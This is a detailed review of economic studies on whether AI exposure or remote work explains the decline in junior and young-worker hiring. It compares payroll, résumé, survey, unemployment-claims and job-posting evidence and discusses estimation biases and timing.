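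This is an example of omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a cause that is correlated with one it includes, the included one gets credit for both. In a simple regression, the size of the bias follows from a formula:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with remote work included + (remote-work estimate × rise in remote-work exposure that goes with a one-unit rise in AI exposure)

The figures for hires by state and occupation imply that an occupation one standard deviation higher in AI exposure was about 0.66 standard deviations higher in remote-work exposure. So

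−1.34 ≈ −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.66)

Remote work accounts for about 0.93 of the 1.34 points that seemed to be due to AI. By the same formula, leaving out AI overstates the effect of remote work, but only by 0.41 × 0.66, or 0.27 points, because the AI estimate is small.

The joint estimates are less precise than the separate ones. The 95% confidence interval for AI runs from −1.12 to +0.30, so an AI effect almost as large as the original estimate remains possible. The one-point gap between the remote-work and AI estimates is also uncertain, because when two exposures are positively correlated, an error that overstates one effect usually understates the other. This regression is therefore good evidence that remote work matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than AI.

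Lambert and Schindler compare financial analysts with construction carpenters, whose exposure to remote work is about two standard deviations lower. Their estimates imply that by 2025, about one in 20 analyst hires had switched from junior to senior relative to carpenters. But if the average junior share of hires fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, and the declines in these two occupations differ by about 5, the share must also have fallen by several points in jobs with little remote work, a decline that differences in exposure don't explain.

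If pay can adjust, the model also predicts a wider gap between senior and junior starting salaries. The economists found the gap grew by about 6% with each standard deviation of remote-work exposure and did not grow with AI exposure. This fits their account. However, Revelio estimates some of the salaries, and the economists treat them as a rough signal of pay.

### Where the two rankings disagree

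A regression that includes both AI exposure and remote work can separate their effects only by using occupations that rank high on one and low on the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, who have high AI exposure but mostly work on site, and to lawyers and family therapists, who can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should have held up among the tellers and fallen among the therapists.

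Lambert and Schindler repeated their regressions 18 times, leaving out one major group of occupations each time, and the remote-work estimate stayed negative and significant in every case. But in the comparison within firms, the gap between the remote-work and AI estimates depended largely on clerical jobs. Leaving out office and administrative support changed the estimates for hires from −1.57 to −1.14 for remote work and from −0.45 to −1.03 for AI, after which both were significant and nearly equal.

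AI appears unimportant to the fall in hiring partly because junior hiring held up in clerical jobs with high exposure scores. That could mean that AI exposure doesn't reduce junior hiring, or that the scores overstate AI's role in clerical work, since Brookings found low actual AI use in several of these occupations.

The results also depend on how remote work is measured. An older index by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman rates whether people could do a job at home, not whether employers offered remote work. With that index, the AI estimate for hires by state and occupation was −1.17 and the remote-work estimate was −2.54, both significant. Within firms, the two were nearly equal, at −1.23 and −1.22. Across 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and comparisons, the remote-work estimate was always negative and was significant in 22.

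One reason for the difference may be that offers of remote work in 2021 and 2022 also reflected competition for staff. Employers in the tightest labor markets had the most reason to offer remote work. An occupation that boomed in 2021 could therefore rank high on this measure and then lose junior jobs when the boom ended.

Education is another possible omitted variable. The main regressions don't control for the share of graduates in each occupation, although that control halves the AI estimate in the payroll data. Remote work is common in graduate jobs, so the remote-work estimate might also shrink with this control. An unmeasured factor would not need to be very strong to eliminate the remote-work estimate. Lambert and Schindler calculate that it would have to explain 4% to 8% of the remaining variation in both exposure and junior share, compared with 0.4% to 2% for the AI estimate.

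### Firms that offered remote work

An occupation's exposure doesn't show what a particular employer did, so Lambert and Schindler identified firms that had advertised at least one job offering remote work in 2021 or 2022. They sorted each firm's occupations into 25 cells, by quintile of AI exposure and quintile of remote-work exposure, and compared firms in the same cell.

From 2017–2019 to 2023–2025, the junior share of hires fell by 1.3 points more at firms that had offered remote work than at firms that had not. The gap was 1.0 point when the economists also controlled for both exposures. The results for job advertisements were almost the same. This is a better test than comparing occupations because the type of work stays roughly constant while only some employers offered remote work.

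The main weakness is that firms chose whether to offer remote work. Those that offered it in 2021 were recruiting at the time, and they may have been growing faster or using newer technology than similar firms that did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, AI could account for some of the 1.0 point. Lambert and Schindler could not check this because they had no comparable measure of firms' AI use.

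Their comparison across states supports the remote-work explanation less strongly. The junior share of hires fell by 2.0 points more for each standard deviation increase in the remote work employers offered in an occupation and state. When the economists controlled for the occupation's overall remote-work exposure, the estimate dropped to 0.1 points and was no longer significant. This second regression mostly compares the same occupation in different states, so it provides little evidence that, say, accounting firms cut junior hiring more in states where they offered more remote work. The economists had expected a drop because the two measures overlap so much, which also makes the estimate imprecise. For advertisements, a significant effect of 0.4 points remained.

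### The reply from the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to their own regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed quintiles shrank from −0.179 to −0.152, so remote work accounts for only about a seventh of it. The remaining gap was still statistically significant. When they used the Dingel and Neiman index instead, the estimate was −0.173.

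They also found that, among occupations people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed ones, such as receptionists and bank tellers. Remote work can hardly explain this directly, though tellers have other problems, including online banking. Few of these occupations are in the top quintile of AI exposure, so the economists had to merge the top two quintiles, which makes the comparison coarser.

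These tests looked at employment, but Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the state-by-occupation analysis for that share. They used ADP payroll records, the same two exposure scores and 2019 as the starting point. The table shows the estimated change in the junior share by 2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

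| Payroll data, 2019 to 2025 | Estimated separately | Estimated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06* | −1.52* |
| Remote-work exposure | −0.32 | +0.59 |

*Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

This is the reverse of the résumé result. Adding remote work makes the AI estimate larger, and the remote-work estimate turns positive.

Changes before ChatGPT's release weaken the payroll result. In the joint regression, the AI estimate was already −0.64 in 2022, and nearly all of that year came before the release. The 2018 estimate was −0.59, so the junior share in AI-exposed occupations rose noticeably from 2018 to 2019, long before generative AI could have affected it. The unusually high 2019 baseline makes the later fall look larger. Measured from 2018, the change by 2025 would be about −0.93.

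### Why the datasets disagree

Both groups of economists used nearly the same regression, so their results must differ because of the data or how they define a junior hire. The three extra countries don't explain the difference, because Lambert and Schindler still found a large remote-work estimate (−1.40) and a small AI estimate (−0.35) when they used American hires alone.

Résumé and payroll data cover different people. The ADP payroll sample includes only full-time workers and overrepresents large firms. LinkedIn covers firms of all kinds but only people who post a profile, who are more often professionals than warehouse workers. People also write their own profiles, so if beginners are slower than experienced workers to add a new job, the data will undercount junior hires in the latest years, especially in occupations where people rely on LinkedIn.

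The studies also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler classify hires by seniority and count about two-thirds of American hires in 2019 as junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. If a bank that used to hire ten graduates as junior analysts now hires ten 35-year-olds for the same jobs, the junior share falls when measured by age but may not change when measured by job title. If the bank keeps hiring graduates but advertises the posts as "analyst" instead of "junior analyst", the junior share may fall by title but not by age.

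Both results could therefore be right. Remote work could have led firms to hire for more senior positions, while AI reduced the number of young people they hired. Researchers could estimate ages from the graduation dates that résumés usually include. Recalculating the junior share by age in the résumé data would show whether the disagreement comes from the definition of "junior" or from the sample.

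### What measurement error could do

Random errors in the AI exposure scores would cause a regression that includes both AI and remote-work exposure to overstate the effect of remote work. Remote-work exposure is correlated with true AI exposure, so the regression would attribute to remote work part of the AI effect that the faulty scores miss.

Lambert and Schindler used simulations to test whether noise in the AI scores could explain their findings. They assumed that AI had reduced the junior share by 1.83 points per standard deviation and that remote work had no effect, then added noise until it made up half of the variation in the AI scores. The typical estimates were −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work, so much of AI's effect was wrongly attributed to remote work. But only 4.8% of the simulations resembled the real result, in that remote work was significant, AI was not, and the remote-work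 estimate was at least three times as large. They conclude that noise is very unlikely to be the explanation.

The simulation probably understates the risk. It treats the existing AI-exposure scores as exact and adds noise to them, which lowers their correlation with remote-work exposure from about 0.69 to 0.49. In the real data, the 0.69 correlation already reflects any noise in the scores. If half of their variation were noise, true AI exposure would be almost perfectly correlated with remote-work exposure, and hardly any occupations would differ enough on the two measures to tell them apart.

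One can instead work backwards from the separate and joint estimates for hires by state and occupation. The table shows the true effects that would have produced those estimates if only the AI scores contained random error.

| Share of variation in AI scores that is genuine | Effect of AI | Effect of remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 75% | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 60% | −1.1 | −0.8 |

At just over 50%, the effect of remote work disappears. Errors in the remote-work scores would push the other way.

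A British study gives some idea of which row is realistic. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate how much AI could help with 44 kinds of task in each of 25 groups of occupations. About 75% of the variation in a single model's ratings came from differences between tasks and occupations that the models agreed on. The figure for whole occupations could be higher, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out, or lower, because the models may share mistakes.

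Lambert and Schindler also tried to remove measurement error by using only the variation that each AI index shares with the other two. With the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, this roughly doubled the AI estimate for hires, from −0.41 to about −0.8, while the remote-work estimate stayed negative and significant. With the other two indices, the method gave results that random error could not produce, such as a negative estimate of the share of an index's variation that is genuine. Measurement error may well hide part of AI's effect, but it would have to be severe to explain the entire remote-work effect.

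### British job advertisements

Henseke and colleagues also used their ratings to study online job advertisements in Britain. They compared more and less exposed occupations in the same local area before and after ChatGPT's release, allowing for shocks that hit a whole region or a broad group of occupations. They measured an occupation's teleworkability as the share of its full-time workers who mainly worked from home in the year to June 2022.

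Without a control for teleworkability, new job advertisements fell by an estimated 13% more after 2022 at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than at the 25th (−0.137 in logarithms). Adding the control changed the estimate to +0.094, or about 10% more advertisements, and it was no longer statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that AI created jobs in exposed occupations, because AI exposure and teleworkability had a correlation of 0.82, which leaves only about a third of the variation in AI exposure independent of remote work. The result also depended on which language model supplied the ratings. Ratings from seven of the nine models gave significant positive estimates, as high as +0.167, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave estimates just below zero. An economist who used only one model could have reported either a clear increase in advertisements or no effect, without knowing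 that the finding depended on the choice of model.

Henseke and colleagues conclude that their data cannot clearly separate the effect of remote work from that of AI exposure, and they do not attribute the fall in job advertisements to either. The gap between more and less exposed occupations had also been changing before ChatGPT, so even the first estimate does not isolate AI's effect. The figures cover advertisements at every level of experience, so they measure overall demand for exposed occupations rather than demand for beginners.

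More accurate scores would help only a little if AI and remote work affect the same occupations. Changes in remote work at individual firms would be more informative. When a company orders its staff back to the office, supervision becomes easier but AI can do as much as before. If remote work is the main reason for weak junior hiring, such companies should start hiring more beginners than similar companies that stay remote.

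## How large the fall is in national data

The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed occupations is much larger in ADP payroll records than in the best national survey. In the ADP records, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The gap was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to a large sample of households every year.

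Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison to check their own results. The 95% confidence interval for the survey estimate runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point gap in the other direction, so young workers in exposed occupations may not have fallen behind at all. But the interval excludes anything close to 13.2 points, so chance in who answered the survey can't explain the difference between the two sources. The payroll sample's restriction to full-time employees can't explain it either, because the survey gap was still only 1.9 points when the economists applied the same restriction to the survey.

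The comparison ends in 2024, the last year of survey data then available. The payroll gap has since grown to about 20.5 points, and later surveys may also show a larger gap.

### Where the two sources agree

The table compares the two sources by sector, for full-time employees aged 22 to 25.

| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, payroll | Gap, survey | Gap, payroll |
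|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 22% | 34% | −21.3* | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5* | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

*Gaps are differences in employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most and least exposed quintiles, in percentage points. Asterisks mark survey gaps that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

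In professional, information and financial services, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 8% in the survey and by 6% in ADP's payroll records, so the decline in these industries is not specific to ADP's clients. The gap of more than 20 points between the most and least exposed jobs is less certain than the decline, because over half of it comes from growth in the least exposed jobs, which the survey measures imprecisely.

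The sources differ most for education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in these sectors rose by 13% in the most exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the least exposed. In the payroll records, it rose in both groups, and by more in the least exposed jobs.

### Why the payroll gap is larger

ADP's sample has more young workers in the industries where exposed jobs did badly, and fewer in the sector where the survey shows those jobs doing well. In a rough calculation, weighting each source's sector gaps by the other's employment shares shrinks the payroll gap by about 2 points and widens the survey gap by about 4. The two gaps differ by 11 points, so industry mix probably explains less than half of the difference.

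Few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than ten employees, which may explain some of the rest. If large companies cut junior hiring and small ones took on the same young people, the payroll records would include the cuts but miss the offsetting hiring. Using a fixed set of firms seems to matter less, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample. That test still covers only ADP's clients, so it could miss hiring at other new firms, and applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. But the economists cite research suggesting that startups built around AI have small, relatively senior staffs, so these firms may not have hired many of the young people missing from the ADP data.

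The sources also assign occupations differently, ADP from employers' job titles and the Census Bureau from people's descriptions of their own jobs. Random mistakes in either source would mix exposed and less exposed workers and make the measured gap too small. The sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which suggests that such mistakes are not a major problem there.

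An error in the survey, rather than in the payroll records, may explain part of the discrepancy. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to represent a certain number of people, so that the totals match its population estimates. In 2024 the bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which mostly affected the weights of people living in a home that someone else in the household owns or rents. These people make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, and the average weight fell more in the least exposed quintile. The change made employment in the least exposed jobs look weaker, which narrowed the gap between them and the most exposed jobs.

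Without the weights, the survey gap among full-time employees is 4.2 points instead of 1.9. But the unweighted figure relies on raw counts of respondents, which change whenever more or fewer people answer, and it still leaves about 9 points of the discrepancy unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to the ADP sample but its direction is consistent with national data. Tucker's analysis of administrative records of employment by age and industry, done for the Census Bureau, also points in that direction.

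### Studies of all workers

Most studies that find little or no effect of AI on employment look at workers of all ages, and many use the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. That survey is too small to track beginners in a single occupation. Each month it reaches between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. If the count is typically 35, chance will often move it by about 6, or 17%, nearly as large as the fall economists are looking for.

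The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, used the survey to measure how quickly the occupational mix (the share of workers in each occupation) was changing. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the jobs most at risk should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the lab found the mix broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings' research review, the mix has changed about as fast as it did after computers came into commercial use in 1984 and the internet in 1996, and the pace has not increased since ChatGPT's release.

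The Budget Lab's 2026 update found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. In a follow-up, Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn (2026) tested whether differences between exposed and other occupations had obscured an effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they still found no relationship after accounting for those differences.

In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, looked for other ways AI might push people out of exposed work. They found no sign that workers in exposed occupations were more often unemployed, leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations, or that industries with many exposed workers were shrinking. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

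Using other exposure scores gave broadly similar results. But with two sets of scores from language models, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

The apparent advantage of exposed workers has also nearly disappeared. SIEPR's figures, which extend the same series to 2026, show that unemployment rose about 0.8 points among both the most and the least exposed workers. Compared with the original figures, they imply that since early 2025 unemployment has risen almost half a point among the most exposed and hardly changed among the least exposed. Some of that may be noise or seasonal variation, but *AI and Jobs* is weaker evidence about 2026 than its original figures suggest.

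### How these studies could miss a large fall among beginners

In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated how large an effect on unemployment would have to be for them to detect it. They scored occupations by combining Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what AI could do with records of how people use Claude at work. Fully automated tasks counted in full, and tasks people did together with Claude counted half. They then compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores with the 30% whose occupations scored zero.

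Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. The Great Recession doubled US unemployment, and a white-collar equivalent would raise the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, which would be easy to see.

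The fall among beginners in the payroll sample might be too small for the study to detect. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 6% of everyone in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022, and the payroll shortfall equals about a fifth of that group. If every missing worker were unemployed and the survey counted them all under an exposed occupation, unemployment in those occupations would be about 1.3 points higher. But some of them have taken other jobs or gone back to school, and the survey lists no previous occupation for people who have never worked. If it counted half of them, the increase would be less than 0.7 points, which the study would probably miss.

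The Budget Lab's measure has the same limitation, because a shortfall of less than 1% of all jobs would hardly change the occupational mix. Consistent with a shortfall this small, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, found that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, which implied only a slight effect on total unemployment.

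So the studies of all workers do not contradict the payroll results. The American Community Survey is a more serious challenge to those results because it counts young workers by occupation and still shows a much smaller gap.

### New jobs and new graduates

Massenkoff and McCrory also measured hiring directly, using the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months. They counted how many 22-to-25-year-olds reported a job they had not had a month earlier. Each month about 2% of young people started a job in an occupation with no AI exposure, and this rate was stable. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. Workers over 25 show no such drop.

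Anthropic describes the 14% drop in hiring as "just barely statistically significant". At the usual 5% level, that implies a confidence interval from almost no drop to a drop of about 28%. In the earlier example, where 30% of an occupation's young workers leave each year, a lasting 14% drop in hiring would reduce employment by about 10% after three and a half years. Across the full interval, the reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The result is therefore compatible with both the payroll records and the American Community Survey, and it can't show which is more accurate.

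The drop may have other causes. Young people may be staying in the jobs they have, starting jobs in other occupations or returning to school. People also make mistakes when they describe their work, so the same job described differently from one month to the next can look like a new one.

Grouping graduates by what they studied avoids some of these problems, because a computer science graduate still counts as one even if nobody hires them as a programmer. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This could explain why graduates' pay fell while starting pay in exposed occupations held steady in the ADP records, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of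 a bank earns less without lowering the average pay of bank analysts.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The largest national estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published it in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the two groups estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Actual white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued.

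Employment in these occupations has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from roughly 32.6 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that would have occurred since then if employment had followed its earlier trend, so that part of the estimate depends entirely on how one draws the trend.

An invented example shows how much the method can matter. An industry employs 27.0 million people in 2005, 26.5 million in 2010 after a recession, 30.0 million in 2019 and 30.5 million in 2026.

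| How the trend is drawn | Expected in 2026 (millions) | Missing jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 2005 to 2019 | 31.5 | 1.0 |
| Constant percentage growth from 2005 to 2019 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| Straight line from 2010 to 2019 | 32.7 | 2.2 |
| Straight line from 2005 to 2019, at half the pace after 2019 | 30.8 | 0.3 |

Starting the trend in 2010 doubles the number of missing jobs, because recovery from a recession then counts as normal growth. The 2005–19 path is more reasonable because it includes both the recession and the recovery. But it still assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing as before, and an aging population or a change in immigration could have slowed that growth even without AI. In the actual data, the shortfall would disappear if normal growth since 2019 had been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the path assumes.

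The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, has described a "white-collar core" of sectors that provide about 20% of US employment and over 40% of GDP. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these sectors' output has kept growing over the past three years while their employment has shrunk. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would companies that had over-hired and found they could manage with fewer people.

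*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* reports a smaller fall for beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it was almost unchanged. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the missing jobs.

The estimate of 1.5 million does not confirm the payroll study. If the shortfall of young workers in that study's ADP sample held across an economy of about 160 million jobs, it would come to about 1.4 million, but the two figures are close only by coincidence. The 1.5 million covers white-collar workers of all ages, while the 1.4 million covers young workers in exposed occupations, including receptionists and customer service staff in every industry. If the national gap is only a sixth as large as the payroll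 gap, as the American Community Survey suggests for 2022–2024, the shortfall of young workers would be closer to 200,000.

### What the size implies for each explanation

A larger fall is not necessarily better evidence for automation. For automation to explain the fall, AI must have replaced about one in 45 beginners in the most exposed occupations by 2024 if the American Community Survey is right, or about one in eight if the payroll records are right. One in eight is a lot for the models of the time, when fewer than a tenth of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, although those that did were often large. Automation could more easily explain the smaller fall, but that fall is also harder to distinguish from no effect at all.

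Whether deferred hiring is a plausible explanation also depends on the size of the fall. If 30 of every 100 young workers leave each year and firms take a month longer to replace each one, about 2.5 more of the 100 jobs are empty at any time. A short extra delay would therefore produce the survey gap. To produce the payroll gap of 2024, firms would have had to leave each post empty for about five months longer than in less exposed occupations. With a delay that long, it is more likely that firms had dropped many of the posts than that they were still waiting to fill them.

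The breakdown by sector is more useful than the total for judging whether interest rates and the end of the hiring boom explain the fall. Both sources show exposed jobs doing badly in professional, information and financial services, the sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider most sensitive to the cost of capital. Both also show young people's employment in exposed jobs growing in education, health and public administration. AI can draft a letter as well for a hospital as for a bank, so this difference suggests that something about the sector mattered besides what AI can do. It could be funding, or slower adoption of AI by hospitals and public agencies.

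Remote work can help explain why firms prefer experienced applicants, but it does not easily explain a shortage of white-collar jobs at all ages, because it mainly shifts hiring from inexperienced applicants to experienced ones. Over-hiring does not easily explain the shortage either, because correcting it should return employment to its old path, not leave it 1.5 million jobs below. But if normal growth has slowed since 2019, much of the apparent shortfall could be the correction of over-hiring.

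## When the fall began and whether it followed AI's progress

AI can't have caused a fall in hiring that began before employers used it or had reason to expect much from it. The four explanations differ in when the fall could have begun and in what should happen next.

| Explanation | Earliest start | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | When firms put usable tools to work, which for most office jobs means 2023 or later | Grows as AI improves and more firms adopt it |
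| Deferral | When managers hear the news, from December 2022 | Eases once firms know what AI can do, unless they conclude that it will replace the job |
| Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom | Spring 2022 | Fades within a few years of rates peaking |
| Remote work | 2021 or 2022, once firms had tried training beginners from a distance | Levels off when remote work stops spreading |

These are dates for hiring decisions, which show up first in postings, then in hires and last in employment.

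ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is also a poor marker for automation, because public awareness of AI jumped that month but AI's capabilities did not. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of task AI models can complete with 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 and every three months from 2024. If AI were gradually taking over work, hiring should have fallen gradually too, and mostly after 2023. A sudden fall at the end of 2022 would be better evidence that firms were putting off hiring while they waited on AI than that AI was automating the work.

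### Claims for unemployment benefit

Frank and colleagues searched unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 for the start of the decline. States report claimants' most recent jobs in 22 broad occupation groups. Dividing the number of claimants in a group by its employment gives roughly the chance that a worker in that group is claiming benefits. The groups' average AI exposure ranges from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computer and mathematical occupations.

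Workers in highly exposed occupations are normally 20% to 80% less likely to claim unemployment benefits than those in the least exposed occupations. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home, and began to narrow sharply in early 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Claims in the most exposed groups rose from a low in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off in the quarters after the release.

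An earlier AI tool, GitHub Copilot, became publicly available in June 2022, but it wrote computer code, and claims rose just as early among office staff and engineers. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused the initial rise. It is less clear that conditions were bad, because claims started from an unusually low level and returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level.

Frank and colleagues also tested how far the change followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In their model, which allows exposed occupations to respond differently to the rate, a rate of 5% accounts for most of the lost advantage. Exposure has no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's release in this model, although the effect looks large and highly significant when the model leaves out the different response to interest rates.

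This shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of something else for the effect of AI when they compare hiring before and after November 2022. It doesn't establish that interest rates were the cause. The Fed's rate was close to zero until March 2022 and above 4% for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, so it was much like a variable marking the periods before and after the release. Any other lasting change in 2022 would also appear to follow the rate. The occupation-level estimates discussed earlier also suggest that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to rates than others.

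Unemployment claims stopped rising after 2022 while AI kept spreading, which Frank and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with an AI explanation. This is a fair point about established workers. But if firms were automating junior work by not hiring beginners, rather than by laying people off, we would still expect flat claims, because most graduates who have never had a job can't claim.

### Graduates who finished before ChatGPT

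To study beginners, Frank and colleagues turned to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and asked whether each graduating class got its usual share of exposed jobs. For each month after graduation, they calculated

gap = 100 × (class's share of exposed first jobs − class's share of all first jobs) / class's share of all first jobs

If the class of 2022 took 40% of all first jobs that started in a given month but only 34% of those in the most exposed tenth of occupations, its gap would be −15%.

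The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same pattern. They took more than their share of exposed jobs for about four months after graduating, and this advantage disappeared after about six months. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse, both before and after ChatGPT's release. In the least exposed tenth of occupations, these two classes did not differ significantly from earlier ones in any period.

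The class of 2021 is the most informative because it fell short in its first few months, in the summer and fall of 2021, when interest rates were near zero and technology companies were still recruiting heavily. Higher rates and the end of the hiring boom can't explain that initial shortfall. Remote work could, and so could competition from 2020 graduates whose job search the pandemic had delayed.

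Recent graduating classes also got less than their share of well-paid jobs, so the shortfall was not specific to AI-exposed jobs. Neither gap changed much when ChatGPT came out.

Graduates who enter exposed jobs usually find them faster than their classmates find other jobs. This was still true for the class of 2023 when Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of May of the graduation year. Without that limit, graduates in exposed jobs from the classes of 2023 and 2024 seemed to take longer than their classmates, but the job records end in December 2024, so the latest classes had less time to find work than earlier ones.

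The pay premium for more exposed first jobs did shrink after the release, by about 70%. Before December 2022, first jobs with exposure one standard deviation higher paid 0.089 standard deviations more, controlling for education and location. Afterwards they paid only 0.027 more. However, the data company Revelio Labs estimated these salaries with a model. A before-and-after comparison would also give the same result if the premium had been shrinking since early 2022, before the release.

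### An early decline in job postings

Job postings, as expected, give the earliest date for the start of the fall. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares US postings for more and less exposed occupations in each quarter since 2018. It uses Anthropic's exposure score, which depends partly on how people use Claude, and treats a score of 0.2 or more as high exposure. Postings for high-exposure occupations began to fall behind those for less exposed occupations before 2022. The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, and the gap has been stable since 2023.

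Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings for exposed occupations did not peak until spring 2022. The two findings are compatible, because postings for office jobs could still have been growing in 2021, but more slowly than postings at restaurants and shops, which were reopening.

The New York Fed economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main driver. Their high-exposure group includes jobs that AI had hardly touched, which is one reason for caution. Fewer than 10% of workers are in occupations that score 0.4 or more, so the group's average could hide a real effect on the most exposed jobs, although other cutoffs gave similar results.

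The economists also compared postings for junior and senior roles within the high-exposure occupations and found no clear divergence. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) also used Lightcast postings in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, but found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations. These results can both be right, since developers are a small part of all exposed postings. If so, employers became choosier about experience in the occupation where AI was most useful, and the wider decline in exposed postings has a different, earlier cause.

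### An abrupt drop in hires

The strongest evidence for a break at ChatGPT's release comes from Tucker's Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, which groups hiring records by industry and state. In the groups most exposed to AI, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped immediately after the release and stayed low. Their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, mainly because fewer were hired, while employment in less exposed industries held steady.

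The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that doesn't mean employers were hiring as many people as before. In the earlier example of an occupation with 100 young workers, yearly hires fall from 30 to 24, so the hiring rate drops from 30% to 24%. As employment drifts down toward 80, the rate climbs back to 30%, because 24 is 30% of 80, even though employers are still hiring six fewer people a year.

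The cut in hiring needed to produce the 12% fall depends on how many young workers leave each year. If 30% leave, it takes a lasting cut of about 20%. If 60% leave, which may be more realistic for people in their early twenties, a cut of about 13% is enough.

Automation seems unlikely to have cut hires by that much so quickly. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the first full quarter afterwards ended in March 2023. Companies had no version with data protections until August 2023. Some employees were certainly using the free website to draft text, and a small firm might have managed without a junior copywriter. But for hires to fall across whole industries, thousands of managers would have had to discover within weeks that they needed fewer trainees.

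Deferral explains the speed of the fall better than automation does, since a manager can freeze a vacancy as soon as they hear about a new technology. Pausing for a quarter or two to see what it could do would have cost firms little. But hiring stayed down for more than two years, and by 2025 employers had learned a good deal about chatbots, so they had less reason to keep waiting. Curiosity about AI might explain why hiring fell, but only a settled belief that beginners were no longer worth training would explain why it didn't recover. It seems unlikely that many employers formed that belief in the winter of 2022–23, based on a chatbot that made frequent mistakes.

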